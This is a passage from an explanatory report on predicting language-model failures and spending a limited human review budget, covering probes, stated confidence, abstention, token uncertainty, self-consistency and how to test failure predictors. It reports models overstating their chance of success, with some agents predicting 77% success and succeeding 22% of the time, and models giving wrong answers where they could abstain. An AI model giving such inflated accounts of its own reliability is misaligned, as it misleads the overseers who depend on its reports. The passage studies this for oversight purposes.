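However, prompt length is a weak baseline to compare probes against. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the words in the prompt to predict the success of three small models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for probes. For one of the three models, the words predicted success slightly better than the probe did. Much of what a code probe detects may therefore be present in the task description, which an assessor could use without access to the model.

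Di Cicco also found that, even with the error message and up to four retries, the model repaired only 20 of the 266 programs that failed on the first attempt. A warning in advance can therefore be worth having, because someone supervising a model this weak gains more from sending a risky task elsewhere than from letting the model retry.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models, or which level of effort, should handle each MATH problem. Routing the problems this way got 92.1% right for $12.56, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 when GPT-OSS answered everything at high effort. A supervisor could also use a probe to decide which answers to financial questions, for example, should go to a human reviewer.

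### Asking the model how it will do

Asking a model how hard a question is takes much less work than building a probe. Li and colleagues, who found only a weak link between student and model difficulty on exam questions, also checked whether each model rated the questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right. The average AUROC over 21 models was 0.56, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5 did best, with 0.67 overall and 0.73 on the Cambridge reading test.

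The researchers conclude that models lack insight into their own limits, but they tested this indirectly. The models had seen the correct answers and rated how hard the questions would be for students. A model could correctly rate a question as easy for students and still get it wrong. The result is good evidence against using such ratings to find a model's errors, but weaker evidence about whether a model could predict its errors if asked directly.

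Studies that ask models to predict their own success find that they can rank tasks to some extent but are very overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

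That experiment excluded reasoning models because they can privately solve the whole task before stating an estimate. The estimate is then no longer a forecast, and producing it has already used most of the compute needed for the answer.

Longer tasks avoid this problem because a model can't finish them while it is estimating. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On one benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates, but the gaps still grew to 15 and 41 points.

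Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference was not always statistically significant. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs produced the best calibrated estimates.

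A supervisor can correct overconfidence that is consistent. If an agent succeeds on half of the tasks it gives a 90% chance and a tenth of those it gives 70%, the supervisor can replace its numbers with 50% and 10% to get a useful forecast. But no correction helps if the agent gives every task about the same number. So the AUROC of stated confidence matters more than its average error, and for the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, it was mostly well below the probe's. The main exceptions came from Llama 3.3 70B. Its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.91 on simple sums, against 0.84 for its probe, and 0.60 on word problems, where its probe was no better than guessing.

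### Models that decline to answer

A model can also signal a likely failure by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often this happens. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Suppose two models each can't correctly answer 400 of 1,000 questions. The first answers 60% of those 400 anyway, giving 240 wrong answers that look like all its others. The second gives only 20 wrong answers (5%) and refuses the other 380 questions. A supervisor can see those refusals without a failure predictor, so a probe or an assessor is far more useful for supervising the first model.

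A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The next lowest was 12%, for another small model, G9v3-3B. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but was not among the three models with the lowest rates. The rates also come from factual questions and may not hold for other tasks, so a model that readily declines to give a date may still never indicate that it can't follow a contract.

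### Surprise at the prompt

A language model gives a probability to every token it reads, as well as to those it writes. The *surprisal* of a token is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

so a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. *Entropy* is the average surprisal the model expects for the next token before it sees which one comes. It is high when many continuations are plausible.

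*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* uses these numbers to predict errors on idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "glass" for the wine in it), where the model has to decide whether a phrase is literal. A misreading may produce an odd pattern of surprisal at the phrase. Averaging over the sentence can hide this, since four tokens with surprisals of 1, 1, 1 and 10 have the same average as four with 3.25 each. The researchers therefore added the highest values, the entropy and measures of how much each token helps to predict the next.

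The researchers scored the predictors by F1, which has a maximum of 100 and is high only if a predictor finds most errors and raises few false alarms. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the seven open models, a predictor using the average log probability found no errors on four of the five datasets. Predictors using the richer features scored between 6 and 34 on these four, and between 12 and 40 when they also used labels marking where the idiom or metaphor was, which a supervisor rarely has. These scores are an improvement but still poor.

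On the fifth dataset, even the simple average scored 87.8. A predictor that flags every item would get the same score if the model failed 78% of them, so the score is probably high because the model fails often. Surprisal at the prompt may be worth adding to an assessor for figurative language, but there is little reason yet to rely on it alone.

### Uncertainty during the reasoning

Once the model starts to write, its token probabilities become available. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured the model's uncertainty at each token, using the entropy, the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, and similar quantities. They trained classifiers to predict a wrong final answer from the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, the first 256, and so on up to the full text. They did this for 23 pairings of a model and a problem set, and found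 two patterns.

In 14 combinations, an early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole. Thoria and colleagues call this *committed failure*. The model settles on a wrong approach early and then continues smoothly, so the later tokens dilute the evidence. In the other nine, prediction improved as more of the text was included, so a supervisor who stops reading early loses information. The researchers call this *persistent uncertainty*, since the model seems never to settle on an approach.

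The measured difference behind this distinction is small. The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random flagging scores the failure rate and a perfect classifier scores 1. Across the 14 committed combinations, the best early part beat the full text by only 0.013, and in most of them chance could explain the difference. The early part did better in all 14, but this was nearly guaranteed because a combination counted as committed only if its early part did better.

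The same model can also show different patterns on different tasks. GPT-OSS-20B showed persistent uncertainty on GSM8K and committed failure on MATH-500. A supervisor would therefore have to test each kind of task separately, and would need enough failures on each to identify the pattern. Thoria and colleagues excluded combinations of model and benchmark in which the model failed very rarely or very often. Their range started at a 15% failure rate, and many systems in use fail less often than that.

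*Self-consistency* means sampling several answers and treating disagreement as a warning. A model that has committed to a wrong approach may produce the same wrong answer each time, which makes the answer look reliable. Self-consistency was still a much stronger signal overall than token uncertainty in a single answer. On a set of difficult science questions, agreement among 15 answers scored about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for token uncertainty. Using both added 0.03 to 0.05.

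Token uncertainty can also save money by identifying questions that don't need repeated sampling. For Gemma4-31B, a supervisor could have skipped repeated sampling on the 30% of questions where the model's reasoning had the lowest token uncertainty, and missed almost none of the failures.

### False statements that follow other false statements

In long factual answers, one invented claim makes another more likely, and the model's uncertainty is a worse guide to the later ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with a stronger model that scored the same text. Entropy rose when a model began its first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. After writing a false name, a model can continue from it fluently and with high probability.

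Chakrabarti also tested *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled versions of a claim. It was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first claim in the run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first claims. A reviewer who checks only the claims with high uncertainty would miss many of the later ones, so it is better to check everything that follows the first flagged claim.

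### Which signals an outside overseer can use

A model's developer can use all of these signals, but customers, auditors and regulators usually can't unless the model is open.

| Signal | Earliest time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | before the answer | the model's weights, or a record of its hidden states |
| Surprisal | before the answer | probabilities of the prompt's tokens |
| Stated confidence | before the answer | ability to send prompts |
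| Token uncertainty | during the answer | probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Abstention | with the answer | ability to send prompts |
| Agreement between answers | after several answers | ability to send prompts, and several times the cost |

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, they could get probabilities for the 20 most likely options for each token from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none from Claude models. Twenty options are enough to calculate the gap between the top two, but entropy calculated from them is less reliable.

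An outsider can also run an open model on the same prompt and read that model's hidden state. Torti and colleagues got useful predictions about other models this way, but such a probe can't detect a weakness that leaves no trace in the open model. Alternatively, the provider could run the probe and return a risk score with each answer. The overseer would then need to mark a random sample of answers to check that high scores go with errors.

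## Testing a failure predictor

Marking a random sample of answers shows whether answers with higher risk scores are wrong more often, but a predictor can pass that check and still be little help in choosing what to review. It may pass because the test items closely resemble the training items, or because the test mixes easy and hard topics that anyone could tell apart. A good test rules out both explanations.

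### Fixing the model, its settings and the marking

The supervisor should record the exact model version, prompt, tools, reasoning effort and maximum answer length, and keep them the same throughout the test. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, show how much the maximum length can matter. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, three Qwen models were cut off before giving a final answer on 49 of 450 attempts at competition maths problems. Two DeepSeek models were cut off on 5 of 300 attempts at that limit, and on none at 8,192 tokens. A predictor trained on the Qwen results would partly learn which problems need long answers, and would give false warnings at a higher limit.

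*Auditing the Judge* (2026) finds that leaving out cut-off answers lowers the measured failure rate wherever they occur, so this isn't a solution if users will receive those answers.

Marking errors can also look like model failures. Yang and Hou's automatic marking put the DeepSeek models 7.9 percentage points behind the Qwen models. After three AI judges rechecked suspected marking errors, the DeepSeek models were 6.9 points ahead. The reversal doesn't show which models are better, because the judges rechecked 70 DeepSeek answers but only 24 Qwen answers. Still, a predictor trained on automatic marks may partly learn to predict marking errors.

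Random marking errors do little harm when failures are common. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) shows that, with equal numbers of successes and failures, e wrong marks among N items move an AUROC of A towards 0.5 by about

$$\frac{e}{N}\,\lvert 2A-1\rvert$$

If 5% of the marks are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.77.

### Attempting each item several times

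Testing each item several times separates the items a model always fails from those it fails occasionally, though even ten attempts per item will miss some of the occasional failures.

The supervisor should spread the attempts over several sessions. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, warns that attempts launched together may share a technical fault or use nearly the same wording. They then agree more often than independent attempts would, which makes the model look more consistent than it is.

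### Holding out whole families

The test items should differ from the training items in the same way that future items will. A random split is enough for a company that expects more of the same work. If new kinds of work will arrive, the supervisor should remove whole families of items from the training data and test on the removed families.

Predictions can be much less accurate when the whole benchmark is new. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, then predicted how hard each task was compared with others in its benchmark. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.399 with the measured difficulties when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when it included none.

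Smaller groups can matter too. Cong and colleagues predicted which summaries would be easy for people to grade but hard for models. Their predictor did worse when they held out all the summaries of a source document together, though it still beat chance.

A single held-out family may be unusually easy or hard to predict, so the supervisor should hold out each family in turn. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report a score for every pairing of a training dataset with a test dataset, which shows how well a predictor trained on one kind of question predicts errors on another.

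### Comparing with simple baselines

Human difficulty, prompt length and the topic's average failure rate take almost no effort to use as predictors, so a more complex predictor has to beat them on the same test items.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, built a baseline that predicts whether a small model will solve a competition maths problem. It used the problem's human difficulty level, its topic, simple counts such as the number of characters, and which of two models was answering, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17. The measurements may therefore add nothing, although a test on 17 problems is too small to rule out a useful gain.

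Human difficulty was even harder to beat as a predictor of AI agents' failures in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). The creators of one benchmark had sorted its tasks into three difficulty levels, on which agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of the time. The level and subject area alone gave an AUROC of 0.826, while predictors based on the first steps of the agent's work reached only 0.732 to 0.752.

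Comparing a new predictor with a weak version of a baseline makes the predictor look better than it is. *Auditing the Judge* measures how well a model's YES or NO verdict identifies correct answers. For Qwen2.5 on school maths problems, the verdict alone had an AUROC of 0.582, while the probability the model assigned to YES had an AUROC of 0.873. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would outperform the verdict but not the probability.

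Sheng and Lu (2026) use a stricter comparison in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They fit one predictor to the baseline alone and another to the baseline plus the new signal, then report the difference. A signal that only repeats the baseline's information produces no gain.

### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

AUROC measures the ranking. To check calibration, the supervisor can group the forecasts into bands and compare each band's average forecast with the share of answers that were right. The *Brier score* combines calibration and ranking in one number, the mean squared gap between the forecast success probability a and the result v (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

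$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - v_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, but the score also depends on how often the model succeeds. Always forecasting the model's average accuracy gives a score of 0.19 if that accuracy is 75% and 0.05 if it is 95%. *Winkler's score* corrects for this. It is 0 for that constant forecast, 1 for perfect forecasts and negative for forecasts worse than the constant one.

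The *operating point* is the risk score above which the supervisor will act. The test results should include the share of failures and the share of successes that the predictor flags at that score, or the capture rate if reviewers can read only a fixed number of answers. The supervisor has to choose the operating point using items outside the test set, because a threshold tuned to the test items will look better than it is.

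### The ceiling set by chance

Even perfect knowledge of every success probability doesn't give an AUROC of 1, because a model can fail a safer item and pass a riskier one. Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.9 on 50 items and 0.6 on another 50, and attempts each item once. On average, it will fail 5 of the safer items and pass 45, and fail 20 of the riskier items and pass 30.

The 25 failures and 75 successes make 1,875 pairs. A predictor that gives every item its exact success probability ranks the failure as riskier in 20 × 45 = 900 of them. It ranks 5 × 30 = 150 the wrong way round, and the other 825 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is

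$$\frac{900 + 412.5}{1875} = 0.70$$

No other ranking does better on average than ranking items by their probability of failure. If two items fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, where q₁ is larger, the chance that only the first fails is q₁(1 − q₂), and the chance that only the second fails is q₂(1 − q₁). The first chance is larger by q₁ − q₂, so when only one of the two fails, it is more likely to be the one ranked as riskier.

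The highest possible AUROC depends on how widely the probabilities vary. For medical forecasts, *Risk prediction for individual patients* reports an AUROC of 0.67 when patients' risks clustered around a middle value, 0.83 when they were spread evenly, and 0.93 when most were very low or very high. So an AUROC of 0.70 can be the best possible on one set of items and poor on another.

The supervisor can estimate the ceiling by having the model attempt each item many times and predicting the outcome of each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts at that item. With 256 attempts per item, Bulut estimated ceilings of 0.917 for Llama 3.3 70B on 64 difficult science questions and 0.981 for a small DeepSeek model on 128 maths problems.

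The estimate is rough when there are only a few attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had four attempts by each agent at each task, in areas such as retail and telecoms. Their median estimate was 0.954 when they included each attempt in its own task's success rate, which makes the estimate too high. When they left that attempt out, the median was 0.855, which is probably too low because three attempts give a poor measure of a success rate.

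A predictor that observes the attempt can exceed this ceiling, but a high AUROC doesn't prove it has learned anything from the attempt. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Using each task's failure rate as the prediction for all its attempts gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that about 99% of the pairs used to compute a typical AUROC are attempts at different questions.

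A high AUROC across tasks is enough for choosing which tasks to review, but deciding whether to stop an attempt in progress requires a high AUROC within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that early stopping is worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

### When failures are rare

If a predictor flags 70% of a model's failures and 10% of its successes, 64% of its flags are correct when the model gets 20% of answers wrong. That share falls to 7% when the model gets only 1% wrong, because 1,000 answers then produce 7 correct flags and 99 false alarms.

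The flags are still useful at the lower base rate, since a flagged answer is nearly seven times as likely to be wrong as a random one. But if a system automatically rejected flagged answers, most of the answers it rejected would be correct. For 64% of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the predictor could flag only 0.4% of correct answers.

When failures are rare, the test also requires marking many answers. Measuring an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03 takes roughly 100 failures, or about 10,000 marked answers if 1% are wrong.

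Marking errors do much more harm when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the marker misjudges 1% of answers, about 10 correct answers will be recorded as failures, roughly as many as the real ones. A predictor with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then score about 0.70. The supervisor should therefore recheck every recorded failure before calculating the score.

### Accuracy-rejection curves and the predictably valid region

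A supervisor who wants to release some answers unread needs to know how many can go out at an acceptable error rate. An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows this by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers as the supervisor rejects more and more of the riskiest ones. (Rejecting can mean refusing the item or sending it to a person.)

Suppose a predictor ranks ten answers from safest to riskiest, and the fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The curve has these values:

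| Share rejected | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rest | 70% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 80% | 100% |

The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of items that the supervisor can accept while keeping accuracy at or above a target. For a target of 80%, it is 0.8, because the eight safest answers include only one error. For a target of 90%, it is 0.4, but it would have been 0.8 if the fifth answer had not been a confident error.

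Chance also limits this region. If the model has a success probability of 0.9 on half the items and 0.6 on the other half, even a predictor that knows these probabilities exactly has a region of only 75% of the items at a target of 80%, and 50% at a target of 90%. At 95% the region is zero, because the model isn't that reliable on any item.

### What PredictaBoard found

Pacchiardi and colleagues used the predictably valid region as a main measure in *PredictaBoard*. They combined 41 models with four kinds of text embedding and three classifiers, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. They trained the assessors on some questions from the MMLU-Pro exam and used them to predict the models' results on others.

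Most assessors were close to guessing, and some were worse. The best had AUROCs near 0.7 and Winkler's scores near 0.15.

The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly. The best pairs had a fairly large valid region at a target of 80%, but it shrank sharply at 90%. Above 95% it was close to zero, so a company that needed this accuracy would have had to reject almost every question. The best pair at one target was not always the best at another, so the supervisor should set the target before choosing an assessor.

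The valid regions were smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not trained on. Calibration worsened the most, and different pairs performed best.

The researchers also examined the largest errors of one of the best assessors, which predicted GPT-4o's results. The five wrong answers it had rated most likely to be correct were to short questions, many of which looked straightforward. The five correct answers it had rated least likely to be correct were to very long questions, often about law or engineering. Ten questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that the assessor relied partly on length and subject. A reviewer who chose questions to check by how hard they looked might have skipped the same short ones.

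### Why other predictors score higher

Other studies report better results, even on unfamiliar items. Predictions from ADeLe's demand ratings averaged 0.75 on new benchmarks. *Beyond Scores* (2026) measured the abilities of 41 models on one maths benchmark, used them to predict the models' results on another, and reports averages of 0.77 to 0.86.

The mix of items probably explains part of the gap. ADeLe covers 63 tasks that range from trivial to extremely hard, so success probabilities vary widely and a predictor can score high. MMLU-Pro is a single multiple-choice exam with a narrower range of difficulty. The benchmarks in *Beyond Scores* are all mathematical, so even a "new" benchmark is fairly similar to the others.

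A predictor's performance also depends on the features it uses. *Beyond Scores* reports AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.87 for individual models on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, so results on this exam, at least in maths, are more predictable than PredictaBoard's low scores suggest. An embedding records what a question is about, which may be a poor guide to the abilities it requires.

Many of PredictaBoard's models were also small and weak. When a weak model picks the right option out of ten, it may have guessed, and no assessor can predict a lucky guess. Pacchiardi and colleagues found high AUROCs only for accurate models. The richest embeddings improved forecasts for those models but worsened forecasts for weak ones, apparently because the classifiers learned coincidental patterns.

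No study has changed the items, features and models one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Failures on a few input values

Random testing becomes impractical for very reliable models. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size, an evaluator needs about 10 million attempts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% accuracy), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs fewer attempts. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models.

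The failures were concentrated on particular values. In one problem, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved a ratio with one cup of water, which the model wrongly converted into 16 teaspoons. In a third, a single value accounted for 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures, and the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

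Kim and colleagues use this pattern to find failures faster. They start with random values, see which ones appear in the failed questions, and draw those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, the sample contains far too many risky questions, so they correct for this when estimating the failure rate:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{w_1f_1 + w_2f_2 + \cdots + w_Nf_N}{N}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

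Here N is the number of questions tried, f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, p is the probability of drawing that version of the question at random, and q is its probability under the new sampling. A failed version that is ten times as likely under the new sampling counts as a tenth of a failure.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer attempts than random testing, but the gain varied greatly. The largest gain came from Gemini on one problem, where a majority vote among 16 attempts decided each answer. With four attempts per vote, the same problem showed almost no gain. Voting removes random errors and leaves the model's consistent errors, which are the ones this search can find.

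The search can give a supervisor a simple rule to use instead of a general risk score. Suppose a model gets 100 of 100,000 questions wrong, and one value appears in 5,000 questions and accounts for 82 of the errors. A supervisor who checks every question with that value would read 5% of the answers and find 82% of the errors, although fewer than 2% of the checked answers would be wrong. A company could also send those questions to a calculator or use them to retrain the model.

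The method is best suited to forms, calculations and other tasks with a fixed structure, where a program can vary the inputs and compute the right answers. Kim and colleagues have not shown that failures are equally concentrated in free-form requests or in larger models.

### Signs that a predictor only recognises datasets

In Krsteski and Meyer's test, a predictor that used only a task's benchmark, giving each task the average difficulty for that benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.806. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715, because the test mixed strong and weak agents. Using each task's measured difficulty produced 0.937.

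The clearest warning signs are an AUROC near 0.5 within each family and a sharp fall when a family is missing from the training data. The nearest-neighbour router, for example, did no better than one fixed model when a family was missing. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found a similar problem in programs that detect unfamiliar images. Their scores were inflated when they had been fitted to the dataset that supplied the test images. Fitting them to more of the other datasets reduced the inflation but did not remove it.

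A predictor may also recognise what is hard for models in general but miss the supervised model's own weaknesses. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on a different model's. The outside probes did as well in maths for all three models tested, and on factual questions for two of them. Much of this was because the models tended to get the same questions right. On factual questions where the models' results differed, a model's own hidden states gave a modest advantage, but in maths they still gave none. A supervisor should therefore report a separate score for items that the supervised model fails and most other models pass.

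### Signs that a predictor is out of date

Suppose a model got 10 of 100 test items wrong before an update. The new version fixes 5 of those but gets 3 others wrong, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Three of the new version's 8 failures are on items the old version got right, and a predictor trained on the old results may predict that the new version will get them right too.

In one such reversal, reported by Sheng and Lu, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open models and found that no signal was always best at predicting these new errors. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text helped more often on harder maths and code.

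The prompt can also affect the number of reversals. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

*RADE* (2026) recommends detecting such changes by running every new version on a fixed set of items and measuring the share of outcomes that change, such as from an answer to a refusal. This share doesn't include answers that change from right to wrong, so the supervisor also has to mark the answers. The paper also recommends using a fresh set of less familiar items, because the fixed set can't reveal problems with new kinds of request. If the predictor gives low risk scores to many of the newly wrong answers in either set, it needs retraining.

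## Spending a limited review budget

Once a predictor has passed its tests, the supervisor must decide how to use the *review budget*, the number or share of answers that people can check. Suppose an insurer's model answers 1,000 customer questions a week and gets 80 wrong. Staff can check 100 answers before they go out. Assume for now that the staff recognise and correct every error they read.

The table compares three ways of choosing the 100. The *capture rate* is the share of all errors that fall among the checked answers.

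| Answers checked | Errors caught | Capture rate | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8 | 10% | 72 |
| Hardest for people | 14 | 17.5% | 66 |
| Highest predicted risk | 32 | 40% | 48 |

Checking 100 answers at random catches 8 errors on average because 8% of all answers are wrong. The 14 and the 32 are assumptions about how well each ranking fits this model's errors. Even with the predictor, 68 of the 100 answers that staff read are correct, and 48 wrong answers still reach customers.

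### How the gain depends on the ranking

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 14 errors requires an AUROC of about 0.61 and catching 32 requires about 0.80. Other rankings would give these results:

| AUROC | Errors caught in 100 reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.61 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 21 |
| 0.80 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 47 |

The predictor won't always catch more errors than the human ranking. On long software jobs, where the time people need is closely related to models' success, human difficulty might work just as well. On an unfamiliar kind of question, a predictor can fall to chance, as the assessors based on word embeddings did on new benchmarks. In the example, it would then catch about 8 errors, fewer than the human ranking.

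The AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but staff read only the top of it. Suppose a simple rule flags 40 answers, of which 32 are wrong, and leaves the other 960 unranked. Its AUROC is 0.70, but staff who check the 40 flagged answers and 60 random others will catch about 35 errors, more than they would with the bell-curve predictor whose AUROC is 0.80. The supervisor should therefore compare policies by how many errors each catches within the available budget.

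Each extra batch of reviews also catches fewer errors. With the bell-curve predictor, the first 100 reviews catch 32 errors, the next 100 catch 15 and the third 100 catch 10. A manager deciding whether to hire another reviewer should consider the rate at which the extra reviews would catch errors, which is well below the average rate so far.

### Leaving it to users' judgement

Many organisations let users decide which questions to give a model and which answers to doubt. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these judgements. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task.

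For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. A small language model trained on the examples could predict whether people would revise their estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81. This test was fairly easy because the researchers had picked pairs that looked either very likely or very unlikely to cause a revision.

People can generalise in predictable ways and still be wrong. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked footballers' positions as they swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that the model would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

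Such mistakes can make a better model do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users give the first model only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. They see the second solve a multivariable problem, assume it can also do single-variable calculus, and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. It gets a third of them wrong, although it is at least as good as the first model on every problem.

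Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using a score that rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when the two rewards had equal weight. It scored lowest, at 0.379, when the weights suited a cautious user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure it will answer correctly. But all eight scores at that threshold were between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers used predictions of people's beliefs rather than new human judgements. The result suggests that users may not get better at judging when to trust models as the models improve, but it is weak evidence about which of these models, all now old, was worst.

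Users' judgement also affects how many errors there are to catch. If good answers about car insurance encourage the insurer's customers to ask 200 extra questions a week about accidents abroad, and the model gets 30% of those wrong, it will make 60 more errors a week.

People's expectations of difficulty are a more useful guide, at least when difficulty varies widely. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people how often they expected an average person to fail at additions, anagrams and three other kinds of task. They then compared the answers with the results of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Models were generally less accurate on items that people expected to be harder. The additions ranged from one digit to 100 digits, a much wider range of difficulty than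 an ordinary exam has.

But even the easiest items needed some checking. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. In a second survey, people often accepted wrong answers to hard questions and did not reject more answers as difficulty rose, so knowing that a question is hard doesn't seem to make users suspicious enough of the answer.

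### Teaching people where a model fails

An organisation can try to improve users' judgement by teaching them a model's error patterns. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 exam questions, then had them read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judge the same questions again.

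Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). The study had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The effect varied greatly by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions.

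An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that such teaching did not help people answer exam questions with a language model's assistance. The two results are compatible, because someone may correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer. A person deciding what to send to a reviewer only needs to predict the failure.

In the insurer's case, suppose staff learn one pattern that fits 60 answers, 20 of them wrong. If they recognise and check all 60, then choose their other 40 checks at random, they will catch about 23 errors. This is better than choosing by human difficulty but worse than using the predictor, and it requires no software.

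Good patterns may become harder to find as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for school maths skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which covered 37.6% of its errors, but only one for GPT-4o, which covered 11.2%. Automatic methods also had trouble describing known patterns accurately. The earlier study's method scored at most 3.25 out of 5, which may help explain why the teaching in that study didn't work.

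### Checking answers to financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the errors that different rankings catch at several review budgets. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered roughly 6,100 questions about company filings, such as how much a figure had changed between two years. Wang compared a probe on the model's activations during its answer with scores based on its output. The output scores were the probabilities of the words it wrote and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

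Wang also counted *confident errors*, wrong answers that the model repeated in all eight extra attempts at the question. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of errors caught by a classifier combining the output scores, and the second is the share caught by the probe.

| Model | All errors, 10% budget | All errors, 20% budget | All errors, 30% budget | Confident errors, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
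| Qwen3-8B | 22% / 27% | 38% / 45% | 51% / 58% | 25% / 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% / 22% | 38% / 38% | 51% / 51% | 11% / 26% |
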